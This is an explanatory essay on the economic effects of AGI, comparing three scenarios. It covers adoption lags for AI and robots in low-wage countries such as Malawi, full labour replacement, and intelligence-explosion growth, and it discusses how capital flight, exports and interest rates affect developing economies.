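# Three scenarios for the economic effects of AGI: AI too costly for low-wage countries, full replacement of human labour, and an intelligence explosion

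## The three scenarios and the economics behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do every task a human can, including physical work. No existing system meets that definition. Economists study AGI because most people live on wages, and a machine that could replace any worker would change the value of work. Transformative AI is a related term for AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not it can do everything a human can.

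AGI could affect the world economy in at least three ways. It could cost more than workers in low-wage countries, so employers there would keep hiring people. It could replace human labour everywhere, so that almost nobody could earn a living by working. Or it could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster, and economic growth speeds up as a result.

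The three scenarios concern separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Whether AI is too costly for a country depends on whether a machine is cheaper than a worker at the local wage. Full replacement depends on whether any paid work remains for people, and an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI speeds up its own improvement. If AI systems in American data centres took over all AI research and improved month by month, a farm worker in Malawi on a few dollars a day might still cost less than a robot that can weed and harvest. Two of the scenarios would then hold at once. Machines might also become cheap enough to replace everyone through decades of ordinary engineering, without an intelligence explosion.

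The scenarios can also follow one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a sequence that starts with faster AI research, which drives progress in robotics. Once robots and AI can together expand the factories that make them, an "industrial explosion" of physical output begins and feeds back into AI development. Early in this sequence, AI might design the robots while people build them under its direction. Manual workers would keep their jobs for a time, but the reward for automating those jobs would be enormous. On this account, the period in which machines cost more than people is a phase on the way to full replacement.

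How long such a phase lasts depends on how fast machine prices fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers solar panels as a precedent, because their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. The price of running AI models has dropped even faster. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) put the fall at over 99 percent for certain frontier models. Neither figure is much of a guide to the price of robots, which need motors, joints and repair as well as software.

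### Tasks, machines and shares of income

Much of the economics here is based on the task model, in which production is a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In a hotel, software takes the bookings and people make the beds, because no robot makes beds for less. Where clerks earn very little, a person may take the bookings as well. The division of work therefore depends on wages as well as technology. At the break-even wage, a worker and a machine of equal output cost the employer the same.

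The automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If running a hotel takes 100 tasks and machines do 30 of them, the share is 30 percent. Full replacement means a share of 100 percent, and whether machines can reach that depends partly on what the remaining tasks are like. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024) summarises an approach by the economist Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which ranks tasks by how much computation they require and has AI take them over in that order as it improves. AI can eventually do every task if there is a hardest one, but if the ranking has no upper limit, there will always be some tasks that machines can't do.

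Nobody knows whether people can keep moving into more complex work indefinitely. Korinek (2023) gives the case for each side in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*. People have responded to automation this way since the Industrial Revolution, and a straightforward extrapolation has them continuing without limit. But the brain is a physical organ that processes information within biological limits, so the tasks it can perform should have a maximum complexity. The historical record fits the first view well enough, but it comes entirely from a period when no machine could match people across a broad range of mental work, so it is weak evidence about what happens once machines can.

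The share of tasks automated affects growth as well as jobs. Barhoumi and colleagues judge that it is likely to matter more than how productive machines become within each task. For example, if a nurse spends half of every appointment examining the patient and half on paperwork, software that finishes the paperwork instantly lets the nurse see twice as many patients. Improving the software further adds nothing, because the time spent on examinations now limits the number of patients. Economists call such a task a bottleneck. The nurse can then see more patients only if a machine takes over part of the examination too.

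In that clinic the software and the nurse's examining are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Two inputs are substitutes when one can do the other's job, as a washing machine does the job of a person washing by hand. Machines as a whole have so far complemented human labour: a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. Korinek expresses this with a standard formula for output in the industrial age:

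Y = A × F(K, L)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, and L is labour. Technology and capital grow quickly and labour grows slowly, so labour becomes the scarce ingredient and its price rises. Output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages rose in parallel. With AGI and capable robots, Korinek changes one term:

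Y = A × F(K, L + M)

M stands for machines, meaning robots and compute (the computing power that runs AI). The plus sign means that a unit of M is interchangeable with a unit of L, so people and machines are perfect substitutes. Because firms can build more M whenever it is profitable, labour stops being scarce and wages fall along with the price of machines. Estimating how far and how fast wages fall takes a fuller model, and someone could reasonably reject the assumption of perfect substitution. The formula also omits land, energy and raw materials. Korinek expects these to stay scarce, which would let their owners gain while computing gets cheaper.

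Faster growth and lower wages can have the same cause. Korinek made this point in 2023 about the models he developed with Suh, in which output takes off and wages collapse because abundant machines replace scarce labour. How the gains are divided depends on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, land and other assets. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60. If AI doubles that income to 200 and the labour share falls to 25 percent, workers' total income falls from 60 to 50, while owners' income rises from 40 to 150.

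But a falling labour share need not make workers poorer. In the most extreme scenario for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages would hold steady if total income grew by a third over the same period, and would rise if it grew by more.

Within one country, a government can tax the owners and compensate the workers, and Korinek argues that a small share of the extra output would be enough. No established institution does this between countries on a large scale. If the workers who lose are in Bangladesh and the owners who gain are in California, world output could grow enormously with little benefit to those workers.

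### AGI with and without robots

The definition of AGI above includes physical work, but many authors use a narrower one. Korinek defines AGI by intellectual tasks and separately assumes that robots able to do any physical job will arrive soon afterwards. Korinek acknowledges in a footnote that such robots will probably take more than five years, and that AGI will probably design them if people haven't done so first. There could therefore be a period when cognitive AGI can do any mental task but robots can't yet do every physical job.

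That gap matters a great deal for poor countries. Cognitive AGI competes with people who work at a screen, and it can serve customers anywhere over the internet. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* predicts that AI systems acting as "drop-in remote workers" would cost much less than people in developing countries doing the same work. If that is right, low wages offer little protection to a call-centre agent or a freelance programmer. They offer more to cleaners, builders and farm workers, because a machine that does their work has to be bought, shipped, powered and repaired locally, and it is hard to do all that for less than a low local wage. A programmer could therefore have no paid work left while a bricklayer in the same city was still cheaper than any robot.

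Cognitive AGI could also help such countries more than it hurts them. *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* points to their small knowledge sectors and argues that very cheap machine intelligence could be used on problems that were never worth assigning to a person. For example, a small manufacturer might obtain designs that would once have required a team of industrial engineers. In the task model, AI would then be adding new tasks and complementing factory workers. The argument is plausible for firms that lack engineers, but it applies less to places that already sell digital services abroad.

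Participants in the IMF's exercise expected capable robots to bring manufacturing back to rich countries, undermining the export industries through which poorer countries have traditionally grown. Robots may well be cheaper to finance and run where credit is cheap and the electricity supply is reliable. A garment worker in a poorer country could then lose their job to a robot abroad, even if no employer at home would buy one.

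Cognitive AGI might also fail to produce explosive growth, meaning growth in world output many times faster than the recent rate of about 3 percent a year. Barhoumi and colleagues describe work by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu that splits the economy into an "intelligence" sector, whose tasks people can do remotely, and a "physical" sector that needs someone present. As AI replaces workers in the intelligence sector, they move into physical jobs. If the two kinds of output are poor substitutes for each other, the physical sector limits the gains from even rapid progress in AI, and growth in both output and wages may level off. Robots would remove that limit by doing the physical work.

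### How others divide the possibilities

Scenarios can also be divided by timing, as Korinek did in 2023: business as usual, AGI in 20 years, or AGI in five. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* ranks them by how much they disrupt work, from mild frictional shocks to a "post-labour asymptote". Schemes like these can easily obscure differences between countries, and *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the consequences of advanced AI for developing countries have received comparatively little study.

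In December 2025, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked through two scenarios over a five-year horizon. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s AI and robots are technically able to do most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios differ only in how fast AI is adopted. Under "baseline diffusion", regulation, job protection, public hostility and weak infrastructure slow adoption, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt the returns from AI. Under "runaway diffusion", AI spreads with few restraints, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with hardly any employees.

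Participants expected advanced economies, especially the United States, to take a disproportionate share of the gains. Emerging and low-income countries would also grow, but by less. In the runaway case, capital would leave countries without reliable energy or clear rules, and migration from poorer to richer countries would probably decline as rich countries needed fewer workers. These are informed judgements, and the exercise produced no estimates for individual countries.

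The two scenarios largely leave out local wages. Their obstacles to adoption are laws, skills, infrastructure and attitudes, and the cost of machines comes up only in a remark about when factories relocate. Yet employers in a country with permissive laws, good infrastructure and a willing public might still hire people because they cost less than machines. Because both scenarios assume the same path for technology, the exercise cannot show the added effect of an intelligence explosion. The note discusses that possibility separately, and says an explosion is not inevitable even if AI automates AI research, because of diminishing returns and the need to validate results.

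*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, mainly compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI systems work autonomously, replace human workers and researchers, and can copy themselves. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher more productive. In Agent World, AI systems count as additional workers and researchers, and their number depends on how much compute the economy builds.

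Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, against 1.8 percent with no AI. The Agent World median is lower, at 4.6 percent, because a minority of very fast runs pulls up the average. Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World's faster growth is no surprise, because the model ties growth to the human population's growth in Tool World but not in Agent World.

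The growth gap between Agent World and Tool World depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of compute can support. The share of national income invested in compute also mattered a good deal. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World because its agents were inefficient and had too little compute. So even where machines can do every job, growth still depends on what a machine worker costs.

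Agent World combines full replacement with AI that multiplies and does research, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also covers a single advanced economy, calibrated to American data, with no trade or spread of technology abroad. Sytsma notes that the model therefore cannot show whether lagging countries would catch up by importing AI or fall behind permanently. The growth figures also do not show what human workers earn. The model fixes capital's share of income at 35 percent and counts AI agents as labour, so rising "labour" income could go almost entirely to the agents' owners.

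RAND has also run policy games on the subject. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 of them, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. Girven describes the format as a two-hour tabletop exercise in responding to an AGI crisis, meant to prepare decision-makers, not to predict events. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers, and Shenk and colleagues conclude that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. The warnings are evidence of what the players fear, but only indirect evidence of how labour markets would behave. The conclusion also assumes that safety nets exist, but in low-income countries, where most people work informally, few have unemployment insurance.

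## When AI costs more than a local worker

Robots and compute cost roughly the same everywhere, because manufacturers ship robots worldwide and data centres serve customers over the internet. Wages differ more than tenfold between countries. A machine that costs less than the workers it replaces in a rich country can therefore cost more than the same workers in a poor one.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000 a year, the robot would save the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, it would cost the employer $48,000 more. A robot that did the work of five people would break even at a wage of $10,000, still five times the pay in Lilongwe.

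### Why machines cost more to run in poor countries

The example probably understates the robot's running cost in Lilongwe by assuming it is the same as in Seattle. Interest rates alone are likely to make it higher. If a firm borrows $100,000 to buy a robot and repays the loan over five years, the repayments come to about $23,000 a year at 5 percent interest and about $33,000 at 20 percent. A buyer in a poor country may also have to pay tariffs and find scarce foreign currency.

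Power cuts and breakdowns raise the cost further, since the repayments continue while the robot stands idle. A robot that works half the planned hours costs about twice as much per hour of work. People lose hours to power cuts too, but an idle hour at the Lilongwe wage costs the employer only about a dollar. Repairs need engineers and spare parts, either of which may be far away. The robot also needs a suitable workplace. As Coefficient Giving points out, China already has many robots making cars, so adding another is easy, whereas Zambia has no car factories and would have to build almost everything around the robot.

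Software instead requires digital records and skilled staff. *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* notes that many firms, clinics and schools in poorer countries keep no structured digital records, which leaves AI with less information to use. The paper also puts managers and other skilled knowledge workers at under 10 percent of the workforce in low- and middle-income countries, against 41 percent in high-income ones. Firms in rich countries typically introduce AI by asking these workers to build it into their own jobs. A firm that employs hardly any of them has nobody to do this or to notice the AI's mistakes.

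*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind the Coefficient Giving example, combines financing, tariffs, power, missing engineers and missing data into one multiplier on the cost of machines in each country. AI could lower this multiplier. For example, an AI system might help a Nigerian chemical plant run when it can't find enough engineers. Latham-Proença hopes for effects like this but doubts that they would outweigh the other barriers. This doubt seems right for credit and electricity, because good advice does little to make them cheaper.

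### How long the delay lasts

Machines get cheaper, so a wage that protects a worker today may not do so in ten years. Latham-Proença derives a formula for the adoption lag, the number of years by which one country trails another in putting a technology to productive use:

D = h × log₂(R)

The lag in years is D = h log₂ R, where h is the number of years machine costs take to halve and R is the poorer country's cost disadvantage. R is the cost of doing a task by machine divided by the cost of having a person do it in the poorer country, divided by the same ratio in the richer country. The base-2 logarithm of R is the number of halvings that would cancel the disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage takes 3.3 halvings, so if machine costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

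The Seattle and Lilongwe wages give a longer lag. If the robot costs the same in both cities, R is 65,000 divided by 2,000, or 32.5. The robot's cost must therefore halve five times, which takes about fifteen years. The robot breaks even in Seattle when its annual cost drops to $65,000, a little over a year before it reaches $50,000. It then takes almost another 14 years to fall to the Lilongwe wage of $2,000.

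Doubling a country's disadvantage adds only one halving time to the lag. If the robot cost twice as much to run in Lilongwe as in Seattle, the lag would grow from fifteen years to eighteen. The lag depends much more on how fast machines get cheaper. With the same two wages, it would be about five years if costs halved every year and about fifty if they halved every ten years.

The formula also works only if costs keep falling until they reach the local wage. Robots contain metal, motors and batteries, so their cost could level off. If it settled at $3,000 a year, a robot would always cost more than a worker in Lilongwe unless wages there rose. Latham-Proença uses the steady decline to describe a transition period, and does not claim that robots will eventually cost nothing.

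Low wages protect workers less where output per worker is also low, because employers care about the cost of the finished work. Latham-Proença's example is a Malawian accountant who earns about one-thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but also processes fewer accounts in a year, so the cost per account differs by much less than 30 to 1. If a worker in Lilongwe produces a quarter as much as a worker in Seattle, the robot replaces four Lilongwe workers, who together cost $8,000. R then falls from 32.5 to about 8, and the lag falls from fifteen years to nine.

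How much the low wage protects the accountant also depends on why output is low. If the accountant is slow for lack of training, that will not slow the AI down, and the wage offers less protection than it seems to. If the cause is power cuts and paper records, they will slow the AI down too, and the accountant keeps more of the advantage.

### What AI agents cost compared with people

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are already far cheaper than workers in rich countries for some desk work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and human workers on the same tasks. The workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agents took 88 percent less time on the tasks both completed.

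Assuming the same output, a worker on Lilongwe's pay would have done the average task for about $0.76. That is less than either agent cost, so in 2025 a low enough wage could still have protected this kind of work. But the gap was small, and AI prices fall quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running AI models to reach a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Even at the slower rate, the $2.39 agent would cost less than the $0.76 worker within nine months.

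Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of a given AI task falls five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested models on 690 office tasks and found that Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, now outperforms GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about one-hundredth of the cost, or roughly a tenfold fall each year. Over the same two years, the share of tasks that the best agent completed rose from 43 to 97.7 percent.

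Prices might fall more slowly for ordinary use than on tests. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. There may also be a size below which a model can't act as a capable general agent, however well its developer trains it. The rate also varies with the level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell only 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models on their science test. If that were the general rate, the lag between Seattle and Lilongwe would be six to seven years.

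The most capable models are getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost rises three- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord criticises the well-known graphs of AI agents completing ever longer tasks for leaving out what the work costs. The cost of running the best models can rise while the price of any given ability falls. A new ability may be expensive at first and become cheap soon afterwards, so a firm in Seattle could afford it a year or two before a firm in Lilongwe.

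Agents can still be poor value on very hard problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested them on speeding up the training of a small language model, a problem that skilled programmers had already worked on intensively. Each 1 percent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR found that people achieve more than agents for the same money once the budget passes a threshold, which ranged from zero to $3,000 across the agents tested. The threshold would be lower still if the researchers earned $15 an hour. These tests date from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

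Someone may also have to check an agent's work, so *Work Agents* (2026) separates the cost of running an agent from the employer's return after paying for human oversight. Suppose checking takes half as long as doing the task. At the American price of $24.79, the agent saves about $12.40 of a person's time, which easily covers its cost. At Lilongwe's pay, it saves only 38 cents, while the cheaper of the two agents cost 94 cents. That agent's cost would have to fall about 2.5-fold before it was worth using, which would take roughly five to seven months at current rates of decline.

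### What robots cost

Estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to about $51. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, contrasts the promised $2 with a public filing that implies about $51 on a single shift, and says the price over five years can be near $40. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, compares $2 with $35. For a 2,000-hour year, the wages in the earlier example come to $32.50 an hour in Seattle and $1 in Lilongwe. A robot at $51 an hour would therefore cost more than a worker even in Seattle, while one at $2 would cost far less than a Seattle worker but twice as much as a worker in Lilongwe.

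A robot's purchase price is the same however many shifts it works, so a warehouse that runs day and night can spread that price over more hours than a small workshop can. This favours large firms with steady orders and reliable power, which are more common in rich countries.

Purchase prices for humanoid robots have dropped sharply, though average prices can overstate the drop. Invest in China's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* reports that the average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots* attributes much of that fall to Unitree adding smaller and less capable models, rather than cutting the price of the same machine. The average price of the full-size series from Leju, another Chinese maker, is a better guide. It fell from about 414,000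 yuan in 2024 to 308,000 in 2025, or 25.6 percent. Humanoid Guide's *China humanoid prices plunge as Unitree cites 72% drop* shows a similar fall for a single Unitree model, the R1, from 39,999 yuan at launch to 29,349 about a year later, although the later price coincided with a shopping festival.

A fall of about 26 percent a year halves the price in a little over two years. This is faster than the three-year halving in Latham-Proença's example but several times slower than the fall in AI prices. The table applies the lag formula to each rate.

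| What gets cheaper | Time for the cost to halve | Lag with a tenfold disadvantage | Lag with the Seattle and Lilongwe wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, falling tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| AI, falling fivefold a year | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Robots, falling 25.6 percent a year | 2.3 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Machines in Latham-Proença's example | 3 years | 10 years | 15 years |

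On these figures, cheap labour protects physical work for around a decade and desk work for a year or two. The robot lags are probably too short because they count only purchase prices, and the costs of installation, repairs and supervision may fall more slowly. Better robots could shorten the lags by doing more work for the same money. The lag also starts only once a robot is worth buying in a rich country, and at $40 or $50 an hour many are not yet worth buying there.

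Whether the cheapest robots could replace low-wage workers depends heavily on what the robots can do. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports the Shenzhen company's claim that this price now buys a humanoid capable of practical tasks. That is about $14,000, or $2,800 a year over five years, which is slightly more than the Lilongwe wage even before interest, power and repairs. If such a robot could do everything a Malawian labourer does, the labourer's low wage would offer little protection against replacement. But a lower price may mean a less capable robot. Unitree's R1, for example, is worse at fine manipulation than the company's larger G1.

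### What a ten-year lag could do to incomes

Even a lag of ten years could have large effects if AI made rich countries grow very quickly in the meantime. Latham-Proença simulates this with the following production function:

Y = (K / f)^f × (A × L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Y is again output and L is labour. K now covers robots and compute as well as other capital, A is the productivity of workers, and f is the automation share. If f is 0.4, the capital is spread over 40 percent of tasks and the workers over the other 60 percent. Because the formula multiplies the capital and labour terms, the tasks left to people are a bottleneck when f is low. As f approaches 1, the bottleneck disappears and growth depends on how fast machines can produce more machines.

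In the central scenario, the frontier economies, which here include China, automate all their remaining tasks over 15 years. Latham-Proença allows a few years for AI research and software-heavy industries, and roughly another decade for power, factories, logistics and regulation. Automation starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, while annual growth rises from 2 percent to 18 percent. The 18 percent is Korinek and Suh's figure for full automation. The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China start with an average income of $4,200 and ordinary growth of 2.5 percent. They get the same boost from AI ten years later. Latham-Proença bases this delay mainly on how earlier technologies spread.

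The simulation compares these countries with and without the delay. Once automation is complete, AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth. Adopting AI ten years earlier gives a country ten more years of this extra growth, which multiplies its income by e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95. By year 25, the delay therefore leaves average income at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been.

They would still be much better off than without AI. In year 25, the formulas give an average income of roughly $108,000 with immediate adoption, $22,000 with the ten-year lag and $7,800 with no boost from AI. The loss from delay is large because immediate adoption would raise incomes so much.

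Latham-Proença estimates the total shortfall over the 25 years at $1.25 quadrillion in present value, about 11 times the world's current annual output. According to Coefficient Giving, shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion. The organisation also converts income into welfare, assuming that a given percentage rise in income benefits rich and poor people equally. By that measure, the ten-year lag does as much harm as losing 1.86 billion lives.

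The welfare loss varies a good deal with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and shows the loss over the same 25 years, with the loss in the central scenario set to 100 percent.

| Assumption | Central value | Loss with a lower value | Loss with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | 10 years | 60 percent (5 years) | 123 percent (20 years) |
| Share of remaining tasks automated | 100 percent | 37 percent (half of tasks) | Not applicable |
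| Growth under full automation | 18 percent | 52 percent (10 percent growth) | 170 percent (30 percent growth) |
| Length of the transition | 15 years | 147 percent (5 years) | 40 percent (30 years) |

Some combinations of these values are unlikely. Falling machine costs drive both the transition in rich countries and the catch-up in poor ones, so faster progress should shorten both. If each took half as long, the final income gap would be about 2.2-fold instead of nearly fivefold.

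The result also depends heavily on the assumption that robots can eventually do most physical work, from cooking to construction. Latham-Proença concedes that the argument matters much less if they can't. Growth in rich countries would then level off sooner, and poorer countries could specialise in physical goods for export. The simulation leaves out trade and capital flows, which could narrow or widen the gap.

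Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objects that poor countries have often never finished adopting a technology. Electricity and the effective use of computers are still not universal across much of the world, generations after rich countries adopted them. Andersen adds that the few countries that did catch up used low wages to enter export industries, a route AI may close. Latham-Proença agrees that assuming full catch-up is "probably too optimistic" and says that allowing for a lower ceiling on automation in poor countries would strengthen the case for speeding up adoption.

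Andersen's point is a serious problem for the lag formula, because cheaper machines can't make up for a missing power grid. If automation in poorer countries stopped at half of the remaining tasks, then in the model, AI would add about 6 percentage points a year to their growth instead of 16. The gap between their actual income and what full automation would have brought would keep doubling about every seven years for as long as the faster growth lasted, instead of settling at fivefold.

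## How AI abroad affects countries where people are still cheaper

Workers who are cheaper than local machines can still lose their jobs to machines abroad. Suppose it costs $1 to sew a shirt in Dhaka, and shipping and tariffs add 50 cents to get it to a shop in Germany. If a robot in Germany can sew the shirt for $1.40, the shop will buy the German one. The worker in Dhaka then loses the order, even if using a robot in Dhaka would have cost $2 a shirt.

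Workers who export nothing also depend on the world economy, through interest rates, the prices of imports and money from relatives abroad. Some of these effects would help them. Economists have built few models of the subject, and the models disagree, mostly because they assume different things about which workers AI replaces and who owns it. The question is still a live one: Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) gave a working paper the title *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*

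### Exports of goods and services

South Korea is the usual example of a country that escaped poverty through exports. AI Frontiers puts its output per person at $67 in 1953 and $33,000 in 2020. American prices rose about tenfold in those years, so the real increase was closer to 50-fold than 500-fold. Korea started with textiles in the 1960s, then moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and later electronics. Low wages made the first exports competitive, and the profits helped to pay for the next industry.

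Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, explains why exports matter beyond the jobs they create. Exports earn the dollars a country needs to buy foreign equipment. They also give local firms a much larger market, with demanding customers who push them to improve. A jacket factory that loses its Swedish buyer might find customers at home, but they would pay in local currency and probably be less demanding. (Proenca is the Latham-Proença who derived the lag formula.)

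AI could also make it more expensive to start exporting. A country could once enter the garment trade with sewing machines and cheap labour, but AI Frontiers says that competitive factories are beginning to need automated cutting and AI-run inventory systems. It cites a prediction by unnamed experts that Bangladesh could lose as much as 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years, but acknowledges that there is no concrete evidence yet of AI's effect on manufacturing.

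The work might move to automated factories in middle-income countries rather than back to rich countries. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent in 2016, largely because of China. A Bangladeshi factory could therefore lose its orders to an automated Chinese one.

Services that people deliver online look more vulnerable. Kenya is planning for a million new jobs in outsourced office work over five years, but VoxDev, a site on development economics, expects AI to displace basic online work such as copyediting and logo design fairly quickly. It also reports a more hopeful view of India, which is that an Indian worker using AI still costs less than an American using AI.

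AI shrinks the saving from moving a job to India, even if Indian workers remain cheaper. Say an hour of programming costs $60 in America and $15 in India, so moving it saves $45. If AI lets both programmers finish the same work in six minutes, the costs fall to $6 and $1.50, and moving it saves only $4.50. That may not cover the cost of managing a contractor abroad unless the client orders far more work than before. If AI can do the whole job alone, the difference in wages no longer matters.

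Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, thinks countries can no longer grow by exporting services, but that this path was always overrated because few could have copied India. One alternative is to expand services for the domestic market, such as transport and shops. Tadepalli doubts that these can grow far without manufacturing, since a transport industry needs goods to carry.

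### Why capital moves to the rich country

Investors can send their money abroad even when workers can't follow it. In an IMF working paper, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, model what happens when they do. The model has a rich region and a poor region with equal populations, which can trade and lend to each other. Both can use the same robots, a word that here covers AI software as well as physical machines. The only difference between the regions is productivity: with the same workers and equipment, the poor region produces about a fifth as much as the rich one. Output in each region is:

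Y = A × K^α × X^(1 − α)

A is productivity and K is ordinary capital, such as buildings. X is the combined input of workers and robots, and α is 0.35, the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. A further number, σ (sigma), measures how readily firms replace people with robots when robots become relatively cheaper. The wage gap and σ together determine how many robots each region uses:

(robots per worker, rich) / (robots per worker, poor) = (wage, rich / wage, poor)^σ

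Alonso and colleagues assume that income is 15 times higher in the rich region than in the poor one, roughly the gap between the United States and low-income countries, and that robots account for 4 percent of income in the rich region. If wages differ by the same factor, the rich region has 15 times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and 15³, or 3,375, times as many when σ is 3. With σ at 3, robots account for only about 0.02 percent of income in the poor region.

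They then double the productivity of robots everywhere. The table gives the long-run results, calculated from their equations.

| Ease of replacing people (σ) | Rich region's gain in output | Poor region's gain in output | Income gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 5 percent | 15-fold |
| 2 | 15 percent | 0.9 percent | 17-fold |
| 3 | 39 percent | 0.15 percent | 21-fold |

The poor region gains little because it had hardly any robots to improve, and few of the better ones break even at its low wages. The model also implies a version of the adoption lag, in which the poor region gets the same boost as the rich one once robots become about another 14 times more productive (just under four more doublings).

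Most of the result therefore depends on σ, and the evidence on it is thin. Alonso and colleagues estimated σ at about 1.65 from how robots per worker rose with wages across 43 countries in 2010. Their estimate from changes over time is about 3 if they exclude Iran, Argentina and Greece, where wages had collapsed, but barely above 1 if they include them. American data on computers and related equipment suggest that σ rose from 2.5 to 3.3 after the late 1990s. So σ is probably above 1, and AI that can do nearly everything a person can would presumably raise it.

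The poor region may do worse for a time before the regions settle at these levels. Better robots raise the return on investment in the rich region. Ordinary capital earns more there too, because robots need buildings and power. Savers in the poor region therefore lend abroad instead of replacing worn-out equipment at home. When σ is 3, the poor region's output falls temporarily, and its wages stay down for longer than the rich region's because its workers have less equipment to work with.

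The savers collect interest from abroad, and the poor region eventually consumes more than it produces. But the model gives each region a single household that owns everything, so it can't show who receives that interest. In Malawi it would go to people rich enough to hold foreign assets, while everyone else would earn lower wages.

A government could try to stop capital from leaving the country. When Alonso and colleagues model a border closed to capital, the poor region escapes most of the disruption but also loses almost all of its long-run gain in consumption. Neither choice is clearly better for a farm worker with no savings, who might reasonably prefer the closed border.

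How much money leaves poor countries also depends on how fast rich countries grow. Proenca cites the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, who think growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is more reasonable to expect over the next 10 to 15 years than double-digit growth. That would pull much less money out of poor countries than the 18 percent growth in Proenca's simulation.

### Interest rates and public debt

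Alonso and colleagues assume that neither region starts with foreign debt, so when interest rates rise, the poor region lends abroad and earns a better return. In reality, many governments in poor countries already owe money abroad. Tadepalli warns that investment in AI is likely to raise interest rates worldwide and could set off a debt crisis, because governments would have to offer lenders the same returns as AI projects.

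If a government owes 60 percent of national income and collects 15 percent of it in taxes, a rise of two percentage points in the interest rate on its debt eventually costs it an extra 1.2 percent of national income each year, or 8 percent of its tax revenue. The cost grows gradually as the government replaces old loans that fall due. It would rise much sooner in a country with many loans due in the same year, and would be smaller in one that borrows mainly from development banks at fixed low rates.

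This could happen well before any robot is cheap enough to matter in such a country, because it requires only that investors expect large profits from AI and borrow heavily to pursue them. Tadepalli calls the explanation rough and says that few people understand development, sovereign debt and AI at once. But the mechanism is standard economics, and the uncertainty is about how far rates would rise.

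High debt also limits what governments can do about AI. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that they have little room for expensive AI industrial policies but can still afford to make it easier for businesses to adopt AI.

### The prices of exports

A country's terms of trade are the price of what it sells abroad relative to the price of what it buys. If Bangladesh sells shirts at $5 and the price drops to $4, it must ship 25 percent more shirts to pay for the same imported fuel. The country is poorer, even though its workers are no less productive.

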